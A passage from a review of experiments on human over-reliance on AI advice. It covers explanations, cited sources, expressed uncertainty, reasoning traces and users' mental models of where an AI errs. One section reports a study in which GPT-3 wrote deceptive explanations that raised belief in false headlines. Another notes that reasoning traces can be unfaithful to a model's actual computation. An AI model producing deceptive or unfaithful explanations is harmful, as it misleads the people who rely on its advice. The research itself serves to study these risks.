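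*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people that tested an account of this kind. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some groups also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers counted any acceptance of a wrong exit as over-reliance, even if the participant might have chosen the same exit without the AI.

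The first experiment varied the size of the maze. A highlighted route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but tracing a route through a large maze is much easier than searching for one. As the researchers expected, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares but reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes. It also improved accuracy in the 50-by-50 mazes. The researchers had predicted a reduction in over-reliance in 25-by-25 mazes too, but did not find a clear one. The estimate for that size lay between the other two, so the effect may grow gradually as tasks become harder.

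In the second experiment, participants received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which are much harder to follow through a maze than a highlighted line. People who saw the directions over-relied on the AI more than those who saw the line, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. However, the researchers recruited this group later and compared it with participants from the first experiment. Because people were not randomly assigned to receive the written directions, the groups could have differed in other ways.

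A third experiment made the errors in large mazes even easier to see. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people reject advice when they can plainly see that it is wrong. The colour change is less useful as a design, because software that can detect when a route crosses a wall could correct the route instead.

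Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward in an experiment with 114 people. In large mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay in return for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations would save them more work.

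These experiments are good evidence that the effort and reward of checking affect over-reliance, because the researchers changed both and behaviour changed as predicted. They don't show that effort explains why explanations failed in other studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews Bansal and colleagues used were too easy for explanations to save any work, and that the arguments for the law-school questions were too hard to check. This is plausible, but neither group measured the effort of checking those explanations. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why adding explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. If an explanation is too much work to check, people can ignore it, and they should then do no worse than they would without it.

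A maze also allows an unusually good kind of explanation. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and one that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is wrong. By contrast, a SHAP chart for a used car might show that low mileage raised the estimated price, but a buyer who confirms the mileage still doesn't know whether the estimate is right. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos adds that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand. Designers can also build interfaces that make it harder to accept advice without thinking.

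### Empty and incorrect explanations

If the presence of an explanation is enough to persuade people, then an explanation with no useful content should persuade them too. Researchers call this a placebo explanation. For example, a hiring system might recommend rejecting an applicant "because the algorithm assessed the application". A recruiter can't learn anything about the applicant or the algorithm from this, even if it makes them more likely to follow the recommendation.

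Most of the evidence on such explanations is about what people think of them. When Chu and colleagues showed image overlays to people guessing ages, people rated random overlays only slightly lower than genuine ones. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Lockey and colleagues as evidence that an explanation, even a nonsensical one, can lead people to trust an inaccurate system. But people's trust in a system can differ from how much they follow it. In Hunsicker and colleagues' own experiment, the charts changed people's ratings of applicants but not their trust in the algorithm.

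The law-school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues come closer to testing behaviour. One of the researchers, not the AI, wrote the explanations, condensing arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and then writing equally polished arguments for the wrong ones. These texts contained no information about why the AI had chosen an answer, yet accuracy still fell when they supported its mistakes. But each text did argue for the answer itself, so people may have accepted wrong answers because the arguments were good, rather than because the presence of an explanation reassured them.

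An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Suppose a hiring system correctly recommends an applicant because of her experience, but its explanation cites a forklift certificate she doesn't have. A recruiter who spots the error may reject good advice. If the advice were wrong, the same error could give the recruiter a reason to doubt it. An experiment on incorrect explanations should therefore independently vary whether the advice is right and whether the explanation is right, and count over-reliance and under-reliance in each combination.

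*Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study with 136 participants, found that imperfect explanations affected both how much people relied on an AI and how well they performed together with it. It also found that the effect of different forms of explanation depended on people's cognitive styles (their habitual ways of processing information). The first finding supports treating the correctness of an explanation as a separate influence on decisions. Every explanation of wrong advice in the mazes contained a visible error, so those results don't show what happens when the explanation of a mistake looks sound.

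### Clinicians who saw a biased AI

The experiments described so far mostly used members of the public and low-stakes tasks. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two descriptions came without AI predictions, so that the researchers could measure the clinicians' usual accuracy. Others came with predictions from either a standard AI or a systematically biased one, whose errors followed a consistent pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

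Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 per cent higher with the standard AI and its explanations than without AI. With the biased AI, Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The biased predictions caused this harm, whereas in the study with job applicants the explanations brought people closer to wrong scores. The study of clinicians did not vary how competent the AI seemed, who was responsible or how much effort checking took, so it can't show which of these mechanisms was at work. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that clinicians need better tools that communicate a model's reasons in a way they can understand.

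A hospital that assumes explanations will expose bias could lose more from the AI than it gains. Based on the two figures, if a share x of the AI's predictions were biased in this way, the gain and the loss would cancel out when 4.4 × (1 − x) = 11.3 × x, which gives x = 0.28. If more than about 28 per cent of predictions were biased, the hospital's clinicians would do better without the AI.

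## Written explanations from language models

Software produces a heat map or SHAP chart by calculating how a model's output depends on its input. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, by repeatedly choosing likely next words. If it advises against hiring an applicant, it might write that he "has changed jobs four times in five years and may not stay". A recruiter needs no training to understand this, but the sentence may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation, and the model could have written an equally fluent one in his favour.

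While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each answer. Only three of the 12 paragraphs supporting wrong answers contradicted themselves.

Kim and colleagues therefore use "explanation" for text that gives reasons why an answer is correct, whether or not it describes how the model produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and plausible if people find it coherent and easy to understand. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It may still help the recruiter if it mentions a gap in the CV that she can look up.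 Even a faithful explanation may not help her if she can't check any of it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants settled on its wrong answer in nine of them. Participants said they judged its responses by their explanations, their sources, and whether ChatGPT contradicted itself.

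The main experiment tested these features on 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, and saw an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta before answering each one. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants did not give an answer of their own before seeing Theta's, so the table shows how often their answers matched Theta's.

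| Display | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. On these questions, the wrong answers tended to sound more likely.

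Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002).

If a model is right in a share p of cases, and people follow a share a of its correct answers and b of its wrong ones, then

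share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Theta was right half the time, and people using it made 53 per cent of their decisions correctly when shown sources and 48 per cent when shown explanations. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would make 69 per cent of decisions correctly with sources and 72 per cent with explanations. Explanations would lead to more correct decisions than sources once the model was right more than about 75 per cent of the time. Showing both leads to more correct decisions than showing only explanations, however accurate the model is, because people then follow more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

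Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 per cent of participants wrote one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28 per cent if they also saw an explanation. However, follow-up questions may not have helped much. In the think-aloud study, people questioned ChatGPT further in 47 cases and changed their answers in only three of them.

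Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model cites.

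Participants also seem to have been less likely to follow wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, but included the claim that more than two-thirds of the continent's people lived in Brazil. Participants followed 70 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83 per cent with consistent ones and about 73 per cent with no explanation. The contradictions therefore appear to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect, but they did not clearly make people more sceptical than having no explanation did. This result depends on only three questions, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random.

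### Evidence on the same screen

People are more likely to read evidence if they don't have to leave the page to find it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim.

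One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. A third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Display | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
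|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants in every group used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had access to the documents, so the experiment didn't test how people would do without them. Participants who chose "do more research" also didn't have to do any, whereas a journalist would.

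Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened them all, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the documents. This had no clear effect on their decisions in this study, but it could matter when a model misreports what a document contains.

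The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment. People who used the evidence more often tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.29), while people who used the explanations more often tended to trust it more (0.26). Both correlations were small.

The trust results are also inconsistent. Across all participants, trust correlated positively with following the system's verdicts (0.425), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative (between −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen only if the groups differed widely in both trust and how much they followed the verdicts, but Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in either. At least some of these figures must therefore be wrong, perhaps because of an error in scoring the questionnaire. Until the researchers resolve this, the correlations between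 trust and the use of evidence or explanations are also uncertain.

### Length and expressed uncertainty

A language model's internal probabilities contain information about whether an answer is right that is often missing from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 people. Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. The study compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and was not shown to participants.

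Researchers tested how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. Their score, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

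The researchers also measured how far confidence was from actual accuracy. They sorted answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Calibration error is the average gap between a person's confidence in a model's answers and the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in 60 answers, of which 60 per cent are right, and 50 per cent confident in another 40, of which 45 per cent are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's error was about 0.29, mostly because they overestimated the model. The error was almost the same whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

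In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version was a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence).

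People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". This wording did not depend on the model's actual confidence, so the researchers simulated a system in which it did by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. In those judgments, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

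Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make people's answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. They gave the same answer as the model in 82 per cent of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look for a better one. The participants had no such option, but a recruiter who reads "I am not sure" can phone a referee.

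### Explanations written to deceive

Language models can also write explanations for claims known to be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of such explanations on 1,192 people, about half of whom judged news headlines and half trivia. Participants rated how true each of 20 statements was from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

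A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation made both effects more than 40 per cent larger, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI. Danry and colleagues found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. But someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation and down three after a deceptive one. Such people would move further after deceptive explanations even if both kinds were equally convincing. The researchers also had not planned this comparison.

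Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the label would not follow even if the explanation were true. For example, an explanation might support a headline about a company's plans by describing something the company did last year. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise bad arguments could protect them, but they did not test this. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback.

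The trivia results need caution because the paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was correct. The estimates above come only from the headlines.

### Displayed reasoning

Some language models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research that found that traces can be unfaithful, meaning they don't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, and that a model can reach correct answers through steps that make no sense to a reader. Users might still take the trace as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a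 summary instead of the full trace.

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw a different display. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against R1's answers, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

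| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 60 per cent of answers correctly when they saw either the trace or arguments for and against the answer, compared with 54 per cent when they saw the answer alone. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't support such a sharp contrast.

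The researchers also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and state that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. But in their own results, it was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47 per cent. It was 42 per cent with the trace, 44 per cent with the one-sided argument and 41 per cent with arguments for and against.

The experiment is too small to rank the displays. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so two groups would need to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the trace and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by that much. No difference for wrong answers was that large, including the drop with two-sided arguments. A larger experiment should test that drop, because two-sided arguments were the only display that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong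 answers while raising acceptance of correct ones.

The format of a model's reasoning may affect whether people can find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They inserted a single error into some of the traces and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but were better at finding errors in the plain steps. The formats they preferred also led them to report errors in correct reasoning more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

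Lim and colleagues measured whether people found errors, not whether they followed the answers. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than errors a model makes itself, because a model that misinterprets a question at the start can reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

How easy an explanation is to read is also a poor guide to how useful it is. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's full reasoning traces as harder to understand than summaries of them. But in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the group that saw summaries judged slightly fewer answers correctly than the group that saw full traces.

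People may also like an adviser's reasons without agreeing with its decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for their children. One AI adviser recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision. A third matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons. Participants chose to ask the adviser that matched only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent of the time. The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed its advice, and the dilemmas had no correct answers.

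### Which features help users find errors

The helpful features give users something to compare the answer with. The evidence is strongest for sources, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and found that they made users less likely to follow wrong answers without making them less likely to follow correct ones. Statements of uncertainty should help if they match the model's chance of being right, but the evidence for this comes from a simulation. Arguments against the answer are promising but need a larger test.

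Long explanations and fluent arguments for one answer mainly persuade people. Longer text made people more confident but no better at judging answers, and Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and wrong answers. A neat structure may have a similar effect, although Lim and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the answers. Reasoning traces are harder to classify because they seem to help people accept correct answers but have not been shown to help them reject wrong ones.

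Sources can be helpful, but they can also persuade people who don't check them. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although most of them never opened a link. Contradictions in a model's text don't have this drawback, but users can't count on finding them. If developers train models to write more consistent text without improving accuracy as much, the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

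## How users' mental models form and affect what they follow

Studies use "mental model" for three different things. A recruiter can feel that she understands her hiring software, know how it produces its scores, or be able to tell when it will be wrong, and she can have one of these without the others. The questionnaire in the age-guessing experiment, for example, measured only whether participants felt they understood the system.

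| What a study measures | How | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Users rate themselves | How far do you agree that you understand how the software decides? |
| Knowledge of how the system works | Users predict the system's output | What score would this applicant get with two more years of experience? |
| Ability to predict failure | Users say where the system goes wrong, and researchers check this against its record | Does the software make more mistakes about warehouse jobs or design jobs? |

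The last two need separate questions because people can know how a system works and still miss its failures. This happened to participants who saw the two-fact formula in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. People can also predict a system's mistakes without knowing the cause, as when a recruiter has repeatedly seen the software undervalue applicants with foreign qualifications.

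Mueller and colleagues see promise in studying mental models by asking people to predict an AI's outputs and then interviewing them. They also warn that experiments can push participants to explain the system to themselves. Someone who has to predict ten scores may look for patterns she would not have looked for at work, so testing her mental model may also improve it.

### Prior beliefs and first impressions

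Users have beliefs about a system before they see its first recommendation. A recruiter may expect hiring software to be good with numbers and bad with people. Whether she follows its recommendations depends on how she thinks its ability compares with her own. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) therefore studies people's mental models of themselves and other people as well as of AI.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that users need to analyse how a particular AI behaves as well as understand the technology behind it. In the study, people played an online game with an AI and then answered questions about it. Those who won more often estimated its abilities more accurately. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning players may have seen more of what the AI could do.

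A user's first few cases can affect her later judgments more than they should, an effect called anchoring. Suppose software is right about 45 of 50 applicants, and a recruiter gives the first five as much weight as the other 45 together. If two of the five mistakes come among the first five applicants, she will estimate the software's accuracy at about 77 per cent (the average of 60 and 93). If all five mistakes come later, she will estimate it at about 94 per cent. The software's overall record is the same in both cases, but a recruiter who follows only software that she thinks is right at least 80 per cent of the time would follow it only in the second case.

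Dietvorst and colleagues studied algorithm aversion by comparing people who had watched an algorithm perform with people who had not, so their work does not test anchoring. To test anchoring, researchers need to give everyone the same cases and change only the order.

Later experience can correct a bad first impression only if users find out whether the recommendations were right. A recruiter learns how the people she hired turned out, but rarely how the people she rejected would have done. If the software rejects 15 good applicants and recommends five bad ones, and she follows it every time, she will see only five of its 20 mistakes. She will conclude that the software is too lenient, when most of its mistakes come from being too harsh.

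### Sound and complete explanations

An explanation can give users information about a system that they would otherwise have to work out from many cases. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything that affects the system's output.

The loan applicant earns £24,000 and has missed two repayments. If the bank tells its officers that the AI rejects everyone who earns less than £39,000, the explanation is unsound, because the AI would approve this applicant if she had missed no repayments. If the bank tells them only that missed repayments lower the score, the explanation is sound but incomplete, because income also affects the score. An unsound explanation gives officers a false belief, while an incomplete one leaves a gap that they may fill with whatever they already believed about banks and computers.

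A fully sound and complete explanation may be too long to use, since explaining a decision about a loan application with 11 features takes at least 11 pieces of information. Such an explanation also may not help users catch mistakes. The apartment formula showed exactly how the model calculated each price, so it was sound and complete, but it did not show that the model overvalued a third bathroom in a small apartment. Soundness and completeness describe how well an explanation matches the system, but to predict failures, users also have to know how the system's predictions differ from reality.

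An explanation may change how users see the task as well as the AI. A loan officer who reads every day that missed repayments took 35 points off a score may start to weigh them more heavily in her own judgment. If the AI gives them too much weight, she will make the same mistake when she works without it. Researchers could check this by having officers judge applications without the AI before and after a period of seeing its explanations.

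People have an illusion of understanding when they feel that they understand something better than they do. Chu and colleagues' results with random overlays and Hunsicker and colleagues' results with bar charts suggest that explanations can produce this illusion, but neither result shows how much the participants knew about the AI. A direct test would have people rate their understanding, predict several of the AI's outputs, and then rate their understanding again. If their ratings fell, they had probably overestimated what they knew.

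*Why not both?* (2023), an online experiment, found that explanations significantly improved both people's feeling of understanding the AI and their actual understanding, so the feeling isn't always an illusion. But estimates of the AI's uncertainty improved people's performance even without explanations. People can therefore learn something true about an AI from an explanation even when they don't need it to make their decision.

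### Failures that users can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study the kind of mental model that matters most for following, a user's picture of where an AI makes mistakes. They call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. If x is a case and h(x) is the AI's recommendation, the error boundary is a function

f(x, h(x)) = true if the recommendation is correct, false if it is not

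The user's mental model is a similar function m(x′), which is true when she expects the AI to be right. The features she can see, x′, may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his medicine, while the AI has his latest test results. The user will accept a wrong recommendation if m is true and f is false, and reject a correct one if m is false and f is true.

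Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ in usefulness. Suppose a company uses software to assign 100 new employees to one of five departments. System A is wrong about all 20 employees with foreign qualifications and right about the other 80. System B is also wrong about 20 employees, but its mistakes have no visible pattern. A recruiter working alone chooses the right department for 70 per cent of employees, whether or not their qualifications are foreign.

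| What the recruiter does | Correct with system A | Correct with system B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 80 | 80 |
| Ignores the software | 70 | 70 |
| Decides only about employees with foreign qualifications | 94 | 78 |

With system A, she can state the rule "it goes wrong on foreign qualifications", so she accepts 80 correct recommendations and gets 14 of the other 20 employees right herself. With system B, she has no such rule, so the best she can do is accept every recommendation.

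If a system fails only where users expect it to, then

share of correct decisions = q + (1 − q) × h

where q is the system's accuracy and h is the user's accuracy on the cases she decides herself. With h at 0.7, a system like A needs to be right only two-thirds of the time to match a system like B that is right 90 per cent of the time. The recruiter would have to decide a third of the cases herself, however, and a company that bought the software to save time might still prefer B.

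Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how well paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learn an AI's error boundaries. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Players could accept its judgment or press a button to compute the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. Accepting therefore paid on average only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

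On average, players came closer to the best possible score as they played. One player's record shows how she revised her mental model of the AI, Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle. After accepting a wrong judgment about a small red circle, she began to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its judgments about small blue ones. After several losses, she overruled it on those too. She then made another mistake on a small red circle before settling on the full rule that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

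Her early rule was too narrow, but a player's rule can also be too broad. For example, a player who distrusts Marvin on every small object will reject its correct judgments about small squares.

Bansal and colleagues varied the error boundary in several ways. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which is understandable because the number of possible rules grows quickly. If each feature has two values, there are 12 rules of the form "small and circle" with three features, and 40 with five. But players scored higher when a single kind of failure had more conditions, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

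Players found irregular failures harder to learn. When the AI, Marvin, failed on most objects of one kind and never on others, players learned when to accept its judgments. When it failed on 85 per cent of one kind and 15 per cent of all others, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half.

The payments may account for part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's judgment outside the failure rule earned 4 cents if Marvin was always right there, but an average of only 1 cent if it was wrong 15 per cent of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). In the second case, players had much less to gain from learning the rule and may have preferred the safe button. The researchers also removed the quarter of players with the lowest scores, to exclude people who were not trying. This probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn, so the results may make the rules look easier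 to learn than they were.

Users who know when an AI will fail can sometimes prevent the failure, as well as overrule the AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers deliberately made AIs stop attacking in certain situations. One AI stopped if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner so that the AI would attack again. The researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may achieve more with a human partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

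### When an update breaks a good mental model

A failure rule that took many cases to learn can become false overnight if the developer updates the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should remain compatible with what users have come to expect. Researchers measure this as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

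Suppose the developer of system A releases a version that is right about 90 employees instead of 80. It is wrong about only four of the employees with foreign qualifications, but also about six others whom the old version placed correctly. It is therefore still right about 74 of the 80 employees the old version placed correctly, a compatibility of 92.5 per cent. If the recruiter keeps her old rule, she will accept 80 recommendations, 74 of them right, and judge 14 of the other 20 employees correctly herself. Her total falls from 94 to 88, even though the software is more accurate. Bansal and colleagues report the same pattern in related experiments, where updating to a more accurate but incompatible AI could lower the joint performance of the person and the AI.

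### Volunteers who could not describe an AI's errors

Players of the Marvin game had simple objects, clear rules and money at stake. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a more realistic task. They recruited 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each one is flowing or has stalled.

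Participants first judged videos alone. They then judged 40 videos with an AI's recommendation and learned the correct answer after each one, followed by another 40 with the AI but without learning the answers. The researchers simulated the AI so that it made ten errors in each set of 40. A balanced version missed five stalled vessels and raised five false alarms on flowing ones. Another version missed nine stalls and raised one false alarm, and a third missed one stall and raised nine false alarms.

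At the end, the researchers asked on which kind of vessel the AI made more errors:

| Version of the AI | More on stalled | Equal | More on flowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Mostly missed stalls | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Mostly false alarms | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Only nine of the 33 people who answered after using a lopsided version named the right kind of vessel. People with a lopsided AI answered "equal" about as often as people with the balanced one (64 and 63 per cent), so even the balanced group's correct answers were probably a default. The imbalance was large, with nine out of ten errors of one kind, but participants had seen the AI make only ten errors with feedback, while concentrating on a difficult task.

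The pattern was also hard to apply. Users who don't yet know whether a vessel is flowing can't directly use "It fails on flowing vessels". They need to turn it into a rule about what the AI recommends. The version with false alarms was right 19 times out of 28 (68 per cent) when it recommended "stalled", and 11 times out of 12 when it recommended "flowing". Both recommendations were sometimes wrong, so the error boundary resembled the kind that players of the Marvin game found hardest to learn.

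Participants nevertheless accepted a smaller share of the wrong recommendations from the version with false alarms (about 32 per cent) than from the version that missed stalls (52 per cent). Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' own skills. Working alone, they recognised about three-quarters of the flowing vessels but fewer than 60 per cent of the stalled ones, so they could see that many of the false alarms were wrong. People who know the task can thus overrule an AI when it is wrong, even without an accurate mental model of it.

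Most participants did not claim to understand the AI. The researchers asked whether they had a good understanding of how it made decisions and whether they knew what types of errors it made, and 72 per cent disagreed or were unsure on each question. The AI gave recommendations without explanations, so participants had little that could create an illusion of understanding.

Participants' opinion of the AI changed even though its accuracy didn't. After the first set, which included feedback, they rated the AI's performance 2.45 out of 5 and their own 3.19. After the second set, which had no feedback, they rated the AI 3.32 and themselves 3.06. Seeing the correct answer after each video may have drawn attention to the AI's mistakes, which became harder to notice once the feedback stopped. The poor first impression did not last, so these ratings show no sign of strong anchoring. But everyone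 completed the sets in the same order, so extra practice with the AI could also have raised its ratings.

### Telling users where the AI is strong and weak

Designers can describe an AI's failures to users who struggle to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this with 225 participants in three domains by telling people how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. For hiring software, a description might say "right about 95 per cent of warehouse applicants but only 60 per cent of designers". The descriptions helped people with both parts of appropriate reliance, correcting the AI's failures and relying on it where it was more accurate than they were.

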